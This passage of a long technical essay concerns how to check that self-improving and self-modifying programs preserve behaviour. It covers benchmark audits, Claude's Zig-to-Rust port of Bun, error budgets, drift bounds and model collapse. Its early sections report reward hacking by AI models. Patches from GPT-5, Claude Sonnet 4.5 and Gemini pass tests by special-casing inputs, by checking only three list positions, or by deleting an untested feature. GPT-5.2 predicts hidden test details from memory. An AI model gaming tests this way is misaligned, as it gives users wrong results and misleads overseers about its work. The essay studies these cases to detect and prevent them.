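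GSO's developers later examined how models achieved their speed-ups. In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) gave GPT-5 each patch that passed, along with the tests and the expert's solution. They asked it several times whether the patch was a genuine improvement and took the majority verdict. On average, 18% of all attempts passed the correctness tests but were judged to be "reward hacks" that gamed the benchmark. The figure fell to between 1% and 5% among attempts that also reached the 95% speed threshold.

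These rates depend on an AI judge, though the developers checked hundreds of its verdicts by hand. A hack can also give correct answers. For example, GPT-5 had to speed up the exponential function in NumPy, a numerical library. It replaced the function with a wrapper that looks up answers for 16-bit numbers in a table. The table has an entry for each of the 65,536 such numbers, so the wrapper needn't change any answer. The judge still counted it as a hack, because the patch sped up only the case that some tests used and dropped other features of the original function.

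Another case in *Hungry hungry reward hackers* did produce wrong answers. A data library lets users select rows by number, and it can fetch them about 100 times faster if the numbers are consecutive. To check for this, the expert's version compares every number in the list with a counter, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's version looks only at the first, middle and last numbers. In the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, those three numbers are the same as in the consecutive list 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, so the library returns rows 0 to 4 and the user gets row 3 instead of row 7.

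The tests used consecutive rows, reversed rows and random rows, and the patch passed them all. If we pick five rows at random from a table of 1,000, this check gives the wrong answer about once in a million times, so 3,000 such tests would almost certainly pass. But people don't usually select rows at random. If someone takes 100 consecutive rows and swaps one for a row from elsewhere, the check misses the swap at 97 of the 100 positions because it covers only three.

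Tests can also leave out a whole feature. A Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a data-checking library, by deleting the code that let users save certain objects to a file. The benchmark didn't test saving these objects, so the comparison left out a relevant output, the saved file.

### Rewriting the code that AI systems run on

In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and an automatic evaluator keeps the ones that score well. Google DeepMind used it to improve a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini itself. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing tile sizes. Google DeepMind reported that the kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

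AlphaEvolve could change the rule for dividing up the kernel's work but not the multiplication itself. The kernel therefore computes the same product whatever the rule, apart from differences in rounding. This way of preserving behaviour is closer to the restricted rewrites of the previous section than to testing. The engineers did need tests to find out whether the speed-up extended to matrix shapes not used in the search. They collected shapes from real use, let AlphaEvolve search on half of them, and measured the result on the other half.

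A much larger rewrite had to rely on a test suite. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript applications, and until 2026 its developers wrote most of it in the language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. The translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of a pre-release Claude model working at the peak. Two more copies reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong.

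Bun's existing test suite took the place of a proof of equivalence. It was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. Sumner merged the new code once the suite passed on all six platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.39 million comparisons.

The rule of three, which would put the failure rate below one in 20,000, doesn't apply here. Bun's developers wrote the tests to cover particular features and old bugs, so they aren't a random sample of what users do, and Claude kept fixing the code until the tests passed. The suite is good evidence that the port worked in the situations the developers had thought of, but it can't provide a failure rate for others.

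By July 8, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. His team had fixed them all. He explains four of them, most of which came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently:

- In Zig, the argument of an assertion runs in every build. The Rust version removes it from release builds, and one such argument also updated a list that the development server needed. The debug build worked and the release build didn't.
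- Text in a certain encoding with an odd number of bytes used to lose its last byte. The new version crashed.
- A placeholder value reduced the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached that limit.
- One command printed a package name as "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt", because the new code looked for colour markers in the finished text instead of in the template.

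Nineteen regressions is few for a change of this size, but the count includes only those that people had found by then. It also comes from the project itself, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. Users who notice a change after upgrading may find it hard to trace to the port, because Bun's release notes list fixes for over 2,900 issues and many new features in the same version.

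The port was not meant to preserve every output. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, including crashes and memory leaks. Passing the same tests was a better goal for the port than matching every output, because it allowed these fixes.

Claude Code, which ran the copies of Claude during the port, runs on Bun. It switched to the Rust version in June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of Rust source files in his own copy. Sumner reports that Claude Code starts 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone otherwise noticed the switch. An AI system had therefore rewritten a program it depends on, although a person supervised the work and decided when to merge it. Agents that rewrite their own code with less supervision use similar tests.

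### Tests that reject correct code

The Bun port also failed a test that gave it a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required it to return an error. At that depth, the old parser would otherwise run out of memory and crash. The new parser needed less memory per level, so it read the file correctly. Whoever wrote the test presumably wanted to rule out a crash, and the old version returned an error only to avoid one.

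Tests like this are common in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real bug report. A model's fix must pass the tests that came with the original programmer's fix and regression tests checking that unrelated features still work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

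The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems they checked. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. A correct fix that gives the function another name fails before the tests check its output. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

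OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a model kept failing them, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The flawed problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the 500, but the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

A self-modifying system that uses such tests may discard a successor that behaves correctly, as it may with an incomplete proof checker. A test that demands an unstated detail also favours candidates that already have that information. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software and predicted that the hidden tests would check for it.

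## Why do the inputs change when the code improves?

A self-improving program soon takes its successor's code as input, and earlier tests could not have included that code because it did not exist when the test inputs were chosen. Programs that never read their own code also get new inputs when they improve, because people rarely use a better program exactly as they used the old one.

### An improver that reads its own code

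An *improver* takes the text of a program and returns the text of a better one. Let f_n be its nth version, and let c_n be the text of f_n. The improver works on its own text, and the result is the text of the next version:

c_(n+1) = f_n(c_n)

Computability theory allows a program to obtain its own text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene to construct a program that contains a full description of itself, simulates it and modifies it. They find no evidence that current language models have such complete access to themselves.

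If every version passes a perfect equality check, so that f_(n+1)(x) = f_n(x) for every input x, then all versions compute the same function, F. The successive texts are c_1 = F(c_0), c_2 = F(c_1), c_3 = F(c_2) and so on. The first version could have produced all of them by repeatedly processing its own output, though it might have needed more time or memory. Only speed and memory use can improve, and only up to a limit. For example, if f_0 takes a million steps on some input and each version takes at least one step fewer than the last, the process ends in under a million rounds.

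Suppose we know only that f_(n+1) and f_n agree on a test set T chosen before the change. The next input that matters is c_(n+1), and if it isn't in T, we can't infer from that agreement what f_(n+1) will do with it.

For example, suppose f_0 tries 100 rewrites of any program it receives and returns the one with the best score, while f_1 tries 200. The test set contains 50 short programs, and the best of the 200 rewrites is always among the first 100, so the two versions agree on all 50. But when f_1 works on its own code, the best-scoring rewrite is number 150, which f_0 would never have tried. Agreement on the test programs is no evidence that this rewrite is sound.

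We could add c_1 to the test set once f_0 has produced it, and run both versions on it. If the outputs match, f_1 has built the same successor that f_0 would have, so it is no better at improving itself. If they differ, the test rejects f_1, even though a different successor may be what we wanted. GCC's three-stage build can require a match because every stage translates the same source code and the translation isn't meant to change.

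Full equality therefore rules out better improvement, and partial equality does not cover the next round. The improver thus needs a way to judge c_2 other than comparing it with what f_0 would have produced.

The forum commenter's objection also applies to programs that don't work on themselves. Their inputs can change because they have more time, they get larger tasks, their outputs alter what they observe, or people and other programs respond to them.

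### More time to think

The time available to an anytime algorithm is a hidden input, as it was for the delivery company's route planner. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes test positions that researchers had labelled using Stockfish, a leading chess program, with a limit of 0.05 seconds per move. Nobody can reproduce those labels exactly, because the quality of play at that limit depends heavily on the chip.

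Chess is a good place to measure the effect. A chess program usually searches one *ply* (a single move by one player) ahead, then two, then three, and keeps its best move so far. Researchers can record that move at each depth and count how often it changes.

Guid and Bratko (2007), in *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*, did this for more than 40,000 positions from World Championship matches, using the programs Crafty and Rybka. Schröder (2002), in *The law of diminishing returns*, reported counts from his program Rebel playing against itself. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, compared Stockfish's choices at two depths much further apart.

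| Source | Program | Depths compared, in plies | Positions | Best move differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guid and Bratko | Crafty | 2 and 3 | 18,038 | 36.0% |
| Guid and Bratko | Crafty | 11 and 12 | 18,038 | 23.2% |
| Guid and Bratko | Rybka | 2 and 3 | 22,644 | 28.6% |
| Guid and Bratko | Rybka | 11 and 12 | 22,644 | 19.0% |
| Schröder | Rebel | 9 and 10 | 59,032 | 15.5% |
| Schröder | Rebel | 15 and 16 | 2,471 | 2.9% |
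| Carlson | Stockfish | 14 and 21 | 89,692 | 32.2% |

The Crafty and Rybka rows cover positions where the program calculated at most a small advantage. The moves changed less often in positions with a decisive advantage.

Each extra ply matters less as the search gets deeper. Heinz (1999) found that his program DarkThought and an earlier version of Crafty still changed their move in 16% of searches at depths of 11 to 14 plies, with no conclusive sign of a further decline, but he had only 343 positions. Steenhuisen (2005) later ran Crafty to 20 plies and found that the chance of a new best move falls exponentially with depth. The decline is probably smaller than Schröder's 2.9% suggests, because only 2,471 of his 113,768 positions reached depth 16, and those were presumably the simpler ones, which a program can search deeply in the time allowed.

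A speed-up can add more than one ply. If each extra ply doubles the search time, a program that becomes four times faster gains two. Guid and Bratko's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on Crafty. Its move changed between depths 10 and 11 in 24.5% of the positions, and in 7.7% of all positions it then changed back at depth 12. In the remaining 16.9%, the move at depth 12 differed from the one at depth 10. Some positions also changed for the first time at depth 12, so the total could be as high as 32.4%. A proper modification that only made Crafty's search four times faster would therefore have changed at least one move in six.

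Someone who wants the program to win will mostly welcome these changes. *Diminishing returns for Stockfish 9*, a page on the website for Schröder's program, reports matches between two copies of Stockfish in which one had twice as much time. The copy with more time scored 65.1% at the fastest setting and 61.7% at a slower one. Deeper search can also correct plain errors. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) examines a form of chess with 960 possible starting positions. At depth 10, Stockfish judged that some of them gave one side a large advantage, but this advantage disappeared when it searched deeper.

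Monitoring only an average can miss many individual changes, though. Between depths 3 and 12, Crafty's mean evaluation of the balanced positions rose only from 0.36 to 0.39, but its chosen move changed in about a quarter to a third of the positions at every step.

More search can also affect properties that nobody was trying to improve. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) measured how often Stockfish chose the move that a human player had made. It matched people less often when its search was limited to depth 5 than to depth 1, and most often at depth 15. The difference wouldn't matter in a tournament, but it might matter to someone who wants a practice opponent that plays like a person.

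How much a change of move matters depends on what the program is used for. Carlson uses Stockfish's evaluations to help predict the moves of strong human players. He reports that his results are insensitive to search depth, even though the top choice changed in almost a third of the positions.

A faster game-playing program would choose the same moves if it still stopped searching at a fixed depth, but if it uses the saved time to analyse other positions, those are new inputs too.

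### Larger tasks

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating this with the remaining half. If lo and hi are the first and last positions still being searched, a careful programmer computes the midpoint as lo + (hi − lo)/2. Suppose an optimiser replaces this with (lo + hi)/2, which saves a subtraction.

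The two formulas are equal in ordinary arithmetic. On a machine that stores signed numbers in 32 binary digits, they agree as long as lo + hi stays below 2^31, or 2,147,483,648. At lo = 1,200,000,000 and hi = 1,300,000,000, the sum should be 2,500,000,000, which doesn't fit. It typically wraps round to −1,794,967,296, and half of that is −897,483,648 instead of the correct midpoint, 1,250,000,000.

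This error can't occur on a list with fewer than a billion entries, so a company with short lists could run the new code for years without a wrong answer. Suppose it then uses the code on a list with positions 0 to 1,300,000,000, and the target is near the end. The first midpoint is 650,000,000 and the second is 975,000,000, both correct. To find the third, the code adds 975,000,001 and 1,300,000,000, and the sum overflows. The search fails for every target in the last quarter of the list and works for all the others.

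Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes how this bug went unnoticed for two decades. Jon Bentley had tested the binary search in his 1986 textbook *Programming Pearls* and proved it correct, but it contained the unsafe midpoint. Bloch used the same formula in the binary search he wrote for Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The negative position causes an error message in Java, but in C the program may read memory outside the list, with unpredictable results. Bloch explains that lists of a billion entries were inconceivable in the 1980s but had become common at Google and elsewhere.

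In Bloch's case, the formula had always been unsafe, and the code stayed the same while computers and lists grew. An equality check on a later rewrite would have preserved the bug, because a proper modification gives the same answers the old program would have given, including wrong answers on inputs it never received.

A self-modifying system may change many components, and a change to one can enlarge the inputs of another. Saving one subtraction in a search would hardly persuade anyone to search a list of a billion entries, but a separate rewrite can make room for a list that long. Suppose the list has 700 million entries of eight bytes each, and the second rewrite stores each entry in four bytes without losing information. The same memory now holds 1.4 billion entries. Each rewrite passed every test at the old size, but together they make the search fail.

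### Outputs that alter later observations

Many programs affect what they observe next. If x_k is a program's input at step k and W stands for everything outside the program, then

x_(k+1) = W(x_k, f(x_k))

If f changes its answer to even one input, the next input may be one that the old version never met.

A bank finds out whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it makes the loan. Suppose the old version of its lending program approved applicants with a credit score of at least 700, and the new version also approves some between 650 and 700. The new version does well when the bank tests it on past loans, but those records include nobody below 700, because the old version rejected them all. The bank will find out whether these customers repay only after the new version has approved their loans.

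Chess programs have similarly altered the data in their own field. Carlson took games from Lichess, a free chess website, to train a model to predict human moves. Among players rated above 3,000, 76% to 98% of the data came from declared chess programs or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. He removed 2,892 such accounts, which had supplied 21.5% of the raw data. Without this step, a model of the best human players would have been trained largely on moves chosen by machines.

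AI companies face this problem when they train new language models on text from the web, because earlier models wrote some of that text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review research on *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original data. A company could get a different model without changing its training code, because the data are an input to that code.

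### People and programs that respond

Some inputs come from people with their own aims, such as spammers, who look for mistakes in an email filter. Suppose a new filter wrongly lets through one in a million messages picked at random from last month's email. A spammer who finds a message that gets through can still send it a million times. The rule of three gives no protection here, because the spammer chooses inputs after seeing how the filter behaves.

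When code improves, people usually change their inputs for harmless reasons. People who had to wait an hour for an answer may have asked only carefully prepared questions. If the answer comes in a second, they may send half-finished questions and correct them as they go. The program still gives the same answer to the same question, so the improvement preserved its behaviour, but it now receives different questions.

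Speed can also change the order of events. Suppose two programs trade on the same prices, and an engineer makes the slower one faster without changing which orders it places at which prices. Its orders now arrive first and move the price before the other program trades. The other program then places different orders, which change the prices the faster program receives next. A proof that the old and new versions behave identically would not rule this out, because it compares them only at the same prices.

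### Would a larger test set help?

These failures come partly from poor testing, and a larger test set would prevent some of them. One extra test would have exposed the unsafe midpoint. When lo and hi are both the largest signed 32-bit number, the safe formula returns 2,147,483,647 and the unsafe one typically returns −1. Someone has to think of that test, but a tool can sometimes find the problem instead. The documentation of SBV, a library for proving properties of programs, uses this midpoint calculation as an example. SBV finds the possible overflow by analysing the arithmetic, without a list of test inputs.

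Limiting the program's use also helps. If the search rejects any list with more than 2^30 entries (about 1.07 billion), a short proof covers every list it accepts. The last position is at most 2^30 − 1, so the sum of two positions is at most 2^31 − 2, which fits. If lists later outgrow the limit, the search rejects them instead of returning a wrong answer, and somebody can check the code again.

Bloch doubted that proofs alone were enough, since Bentley's program had come with one. He wrote that certainty would require testing every possible input, which is seldom feasible. A reader then pointed out that Bloch's own repair for C was not guaranteed to work, because the C standard leaves the result of a signed overflow undefined. Bloch corrected it in 2008. Even a corrected proof or test is reliable only if its assumptions about the machine and the language are right.

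A company can also keep adding tests after the release by running the old version alongside the new one on live inputs. This covers larger lists and new kinds of questions as they appear. Running both versions on every input takes more computing power than running the old version alone. Checking a random 1% of inputs takes much less computing power than checking them all, and the rule of three then applies to current use, at least until use changes again.

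The old version can't always supply an answer for comparison. Consider a program that finds the shortest route through a set of towns by trying every possible order, at a billion orders per second. For 12 towns, it takes half a second. For 20, it would take 77 years. A better method can solve the 20-town problem in seconds, so people will use it for problems that the old program couldn't solve in a practical amount of time. Tests can compare the two programs on 12 towns, but the evidence for 20 has to come from a proof or some other check on the route.

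When the output is supposed to change, running more tests doesn't show which changes to accept. Running Crafty on another million positions would only give a more precise estimate of how often its move changes with depth. The same is true of the improver that reads its own code, where we want f_1 to produce a better successor than f_0 would have.

Some inputs appear only after the release. A bank can make a few experimental loans below its old limit, and an email company can first give its new filter to 1% of its users. These trials produce inputs that no archive contains. But spammers may not bother to study a filter that protects only 1% of users, so the trial may end before they start looking for its mistakes.

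## How do small differences grow over many rounds?

In each round of self-improvement, a check may miss a harmful change, partly because the new version receives inputs that nobody tested. The risk in one round may be tiny, but it can add up over many rounds. The total risk depends on how strict the later checks are and whether an early mistake makes later mistakes worse.

### One in a million, a million times

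Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, regardless of the others. Then the probability that n changes are all good is (1 − 0.000001)^n. For a million changes this is about 0.37, so the chance of at least one bad change is about 63%. A system that changes itself once a minute would make a million changes in less than two years.

Making each change safer postpones the problem. If the risk per change were one in a billion, the same system would reach a cumulative risk of 63% after about 1,900 years, which may well be good enough. But any fixed risk per change, however small, adds up to near certainty if the changes go on forever.

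The 63% assumes that the changes are independent. They might not be, for example if all the bad ones come from a single flaw in the proof checker. Even then, the chance of at least one bad change is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound). For a million changes at one in a million each, that sum is 100%, so the bound is useless. It becomes useful if the risks get smaller from one change to the next.

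### Error budgets

Let δ be the total risk that a system's owners accept, and allow the kth change a risk of δ/(k(k+1)). With δ = 5%, the first change may have a 2.5% risk of being bad, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the risks of the first n changes add up to δ(1 − 1/(n+1)), which is always less than δ. The chance of ever accepting a bad change is then at most 5%, even over infinitely many changes.

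In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a self-modifying system replaces its current version with a candidate only if the candidate passes a statistical test for a higher average score. Each test uses up part of a total error budget, δ, even if the candidate is rejected. The paper proves that the probability of ever adopting a change that is no improvement is at most δ, provided that each test's chance of passing such a change, given everything that happened before, is no more than its share of the budget. The tests needn't be independent.

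The theorem supports the idea of an error budget, but its conditions are hard for a self-modifying system to meet. The score and the source of the test inputs must stay the same throughout, and the system must not be able to edit the tests or the record of the budget. Induced inputs break the condition on the source, and Wu and colleagues accept that a shift in the inputs needs a new argument. The guarantee also applies to the average score, so a change can raise that average and still alter relevant outputs, unless the score was designed to include them.

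Stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly. According to a formula in the preprint, about 236,000 comparisons are enough at the first change for a 90% chance of recognising an improvement of one percentage point. At the millionth change, the permitted risk is 5 in 100 trillion, and about 994,000 comparisons are enough.

The error budget makes improvements harder to detect when test data are scarce. In one calculation with at most 512 comparisons, the test recognised a given improvement 28.7% of the time at a permitted error rate of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the rate left for the tenth change. Wu and colleagues also prove that if there is a limit on how strongly any one test can favour a change, the system will accept only finitely many changes, so it stays within its budget partly because it eventually stops improving.

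In their experiments, careful testing seems to have mattered more than the budget. In one, the system chose settings for a program that computes integrals. When it accepted whatever looked better on eight comparisons, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. No run did so with the budget, which required about nine times as many comparisons. But no run did so when every change had to pass a test at a constant 5% error rate either, and those tests needed slightly less data than the budget did. In a set of artificial trials, the budget did reduce the share of runs with an error, from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that made no difference, and the system scored lower because it also missed real improvements.

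*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested two versions of this rule on AI agents that revise their own prompts, memory and workflows. The experiments ran for 30 rounds with 200 validation examples for each benchmark. Across all runs, one version accepted no changes and the other accepted three. A "greedy" rule accepted every change that raised the validation score, but 46% of the changes it accepted were not improvements.

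Gao and colleagues' own method limits the expected share of bad changes among those accepted, rather than the chance of accepting any. Its tests can therefore be less strict once the system has accepted some changes. Only 2.8% of the changes it accepted failed to improve the agents, which gained 24.8 percentage points on average. The greedy rule's average gain works out at 23.6 points, so most of its mistakes were probably small or soon made up for.

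Their guarantee counts a change as bad only if it lowers the score by at least 10 points, a tolerance meant to make useful changes easier to accept. Smaller losses can therefore add up over many rounds. Five successive changes that each lowered the score by nine points would all be acceptable, and together they would lower it by 45. Nothing like this happened in the experiments, but the risk is well known in medicine, where researchers call it "bio-creep". A system could guard against it by comparing each candidate with the original version as well as the latest one.

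### When errors feed into the next round

In a self-improving system, a bad change does direct damage and may also affect how well the system makes and judges later changes. This can lead to *drift*, a change in relevant outputs that builds up over many accepted changes.

Let d_n be the size of the drift after n rounds, for instance the share of relevant outputs that have changed. Suppose each round adds at most ε of new error and multiplies the existing drift by at most L:

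d_(n+1) ≤ L·d_n + ε, with d_0 = 0

L measures how much of an existing difference carries over to the next version. Suppose each version of an AI model labels the training data for its successor. If the successor repeats every wrong label and adds a few mistakes of its own, L is 1. If it also generalises from the wrong labels, so that ten of them lead to eleven wrong answers, L is 1.1. If people find and correct one wrong label in ten before each round, and the successor repeats the rest, L is 0.9.

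Working through the rounds gives d_n ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)). With ε = 0.001, the bounds are:

| L | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.16 | 138 |

For L = 0.9, the drift never exceeds 0.01, because at that level each round removes as much drift as it adds. For L = 1, the bound on the drift grows steadily. For L = 1.1, the bound passes 1 within 50 rounds and then no longer limits the drift, which is a share and can't exceed 1 anyway. The real drift may be smaller than these upper bounds because some errors cancel out. After ten rounds the three cases still look much alike, so a short trial may not reveal which one applies.

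An error budget, which caps the sum of all new errors, works for L = 1 because the accumulated error can never exceed that cap. It doesn't work for L = 1.1, because an error of 0.001 in the first round grows to 0.107 by the fiftieth, even if no later round adds any error.

The recurrence does not give the value of L for a real system. Machine learning researchers have worked out how fast errors can grow in several processes where a system's outputs affect its later inputs.

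### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert. For example, it might learn from a person's driving which way to turn the wheel in each situation. The training data contain only situations that the expert got into. If the program steers slightly wrong, it drifts towards the edge of the road, where it has no examples to copy and is likely to make further mistakes.

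Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in 2010. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner makes a mistake with probability ε per step on the expert's inputs. In the worst case, the learner never recovers from its first mistake and has a loss of 1 at every step from then on, so a first mistake at step t adds T − t + 1 to the total. Each step has a probability of about ε of being the first mistake, so the expected extra loss is roughly T²ε/2. It can therefore grow with the square of T, whereas we'd expect only Tε if mistakes didn't affect later steps. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the learner would average 0.1 mistakes per run on the expert's inputs, but it could spend an average of 48 steps per run off course.

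This is a worst case. A car that is slightly off centre can usually steer back, and if each recovery takes only a few steps, the total stays close to Tε.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy in 2011. The learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner gets into, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. They repeat this many times. The extra loss is then of order uTε, where u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is now the error rate on the learner's own inputs. The result assumes that an expert is available throughout and the learner can achieve a low error rate on the combined data.

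A self-modifying system that runs its old version alongside the new one could use the old version as the expert, but only for outputs that should stay the same.

### Why small changes are safer

A second result applies when the new version is meant to improve on the old one. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Developers usually have data from the old policy and want to know whether a new one would do better.

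In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford proved what is now called the performance difference lemma. The advantage of an action in a given situation is how much the final result improves if the system takes that action once and then returns to the old policy. By the lemma, the difference in performance between the new and old policies equals the sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions, averaged over the situations that the *new* policy gets into. Developers, however, can average only over the situations in their data, which come from the old policy.

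Suppose that in any situation the two policies choose different actions with probability at most α, that a run has T steps, and that no single choice of action can change the result by more than 1. At any particular step, the new policy can be in a different situation from the old one only if they have already chosen differently, and the chance of that is at most Tα. The expected advantage in that situation is at most α. Over T steps, the error from using the wrong situations therefore adds up to at most about T²α², while the gain measured on the old data can be as large as Tα.

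For T = 100 and α = 0.001, the measured gain is at most 0.1 and the error is at most 0.01, so a measured gain of 0.05 means the real gain is at least 0.04. For α = 0.01, both limits are about 1, so the real gain could be close to zero even when the measured gain is as large as possible.

In 2015, John Schulman and colleagues based a training method on a bound of this kind. It restricts each update to a *trust region*, a set of policies close enough to the old one for the old data to remain reliable. The practical version limits the average change instead of the largest one, so it only approximates the guarantee.

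A trust region limits how much a policy can change in each update, but not how much it can change over many updates. A thousand updates that each change one decision in a thousand could together change every decision. If the guarantee of improvement holds each time, the thousandth policy scores better than the first, but it needn't behave like the first.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

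The bank from the previous section learned about new customers only after lowering its credit limit. Its predictions can also change how customers behave. Suppose it predicts that a share θ of borrowers will default, and charges more interest when θ is high. Higher interest makes repayment harder, so the actual default rate rises with θ. Say it is 2% + 0.5θ. If the bank predicts 8%, it observes 6%. It retrains, predicts 6% and observes 5%. With further retraining, the observed rate falls to 4.5%, then 4.25%, and approaches 4%, where the prediction leads to a default rate that matches it. If the default rate were 2% + 1.1θ instead, the predictions would rise from 8% to 10.8%, 13.9%, 17.3% and so on, without settling at a stable value.

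Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general condition for convergence in *Performative Prediction* (2020). It involves three quantities, and two of them concern the loss, which is the measure of error that training minimises:

- The *sensitivity* s measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the model's parameters move by one unit, the data move by at most s units.
- The *strong convexity* γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit that the parameters move away from that point.
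- The *smoothness* β measures how strongly the data affect the loss. The slope changes by at most β when the data move by one unit, and likewise when the parameters do.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if s < γ/β. To see why, suppose two versions of the model differ by a distance D. Their data then differ by at most sD, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βsD. The best parameters for the two sets of data therefore differ by at most βsD/γ. Each round of retraining multiplies the difference by at most sβ/γ, which is the L in the recurrence and is less than 1 when s < γ/β. In the bank's case, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and s is 0.5 or 1.1.

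*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that the limit γ/β is exact for gradient descent, a common training method that moves the parameters a little at a time in the direction that reduces the loss. A general guarantee also requires strong convexity. Without it, retraining may fail to converge even if the data respond very weakly.

Neural networks don't have a strongly convex loss in their parameters, so the original theorem doesn't cover the AI models people are most concerned about. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces this condition with strong convexity in the model's predictions, but requires a stricter condition on sensitivity.

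The data can also change abruptly in response to the model. Suppose a city inspects every building with a predicted fire risk of at least 50%, and that inspected buildings never burn while all the others do. If the model predicts no fires, the city inspects nothing and every building burns. The retrained model then predicts fires everywhere, so the city inspects every building and none burn. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a case where retraining alternates forever between predicted risks of 0 and 1 in this way, and notes that such jumps are common wherever people act on a prediction only above some threshold.

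Convergence also doesn't show that the result is good. The bank's 4% is stable because the prediction matches the outcome, but another lending policy might have led to fewer defaults. A self-modifying system that converged would stop drifting, but perhaps at a point that nobody would have chosen.

### Models trained on their own text

When each model trains on the last one's output, rare words can disappear, which is one way the model collapse mentioned in the previous section can happen. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words of real text has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000 words. If the word is missing and the next model only reproduces the frequencies in that sample, neither that model nor any later one will use it.

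In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new set of texts, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models' output deteriorated much less when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every round.

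Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared what happens when each round's data replaces the old data and when it is added to the old data. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data is replaced. If each round's data is added to everything collected before, including the original data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its value after the first round. It stays bounded because the kth round adds an amount of error proportional to 1/k², and these amounts have a finite sum.

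Both studies suggest that keeping some original data helps limit the drift. But the original data don't cover inputs that exist only because the system has improved, so they can't correct how the system handles those inputs.

### Two programs with the same weights

Reinforcement learning feeds a model's outputs back into its training more directly. The model writes answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. To save time, developers use a fast inference program to generate the answers and a separate training program to update the weights. Both programs load the same weights, so they should represent the same model.

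The program that writes the answers and the program that trains the model differ in their low-level code, their numerical precision and the order in which they add numbers, according to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Regrouping a sum of rounded numbers can change the result, so the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program is therefore learning, in effect, from the answers of a slightly different model.

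The difference is usually small, but it can be large for some tokens. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the two probabilities for a token could differ by as much as 1.0, meaning one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. A test of average agreement would probably have missed this.

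*LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a model that handles several kinds of media, reports that a severe mismatch between the inference and training programs on a few tokens, or even one, often triggered a collapse in training. The inference program might give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the training program only 0.01, while the probabilities for other tokens in the same answer differed by about 0.001. As training became unstable, the size of the updates, the randomness of the answers and the disagreement between the programs rose together. Some countermeasures delayed the collapse by only a few training steps. Strictly filtering out the affected data prevented it.

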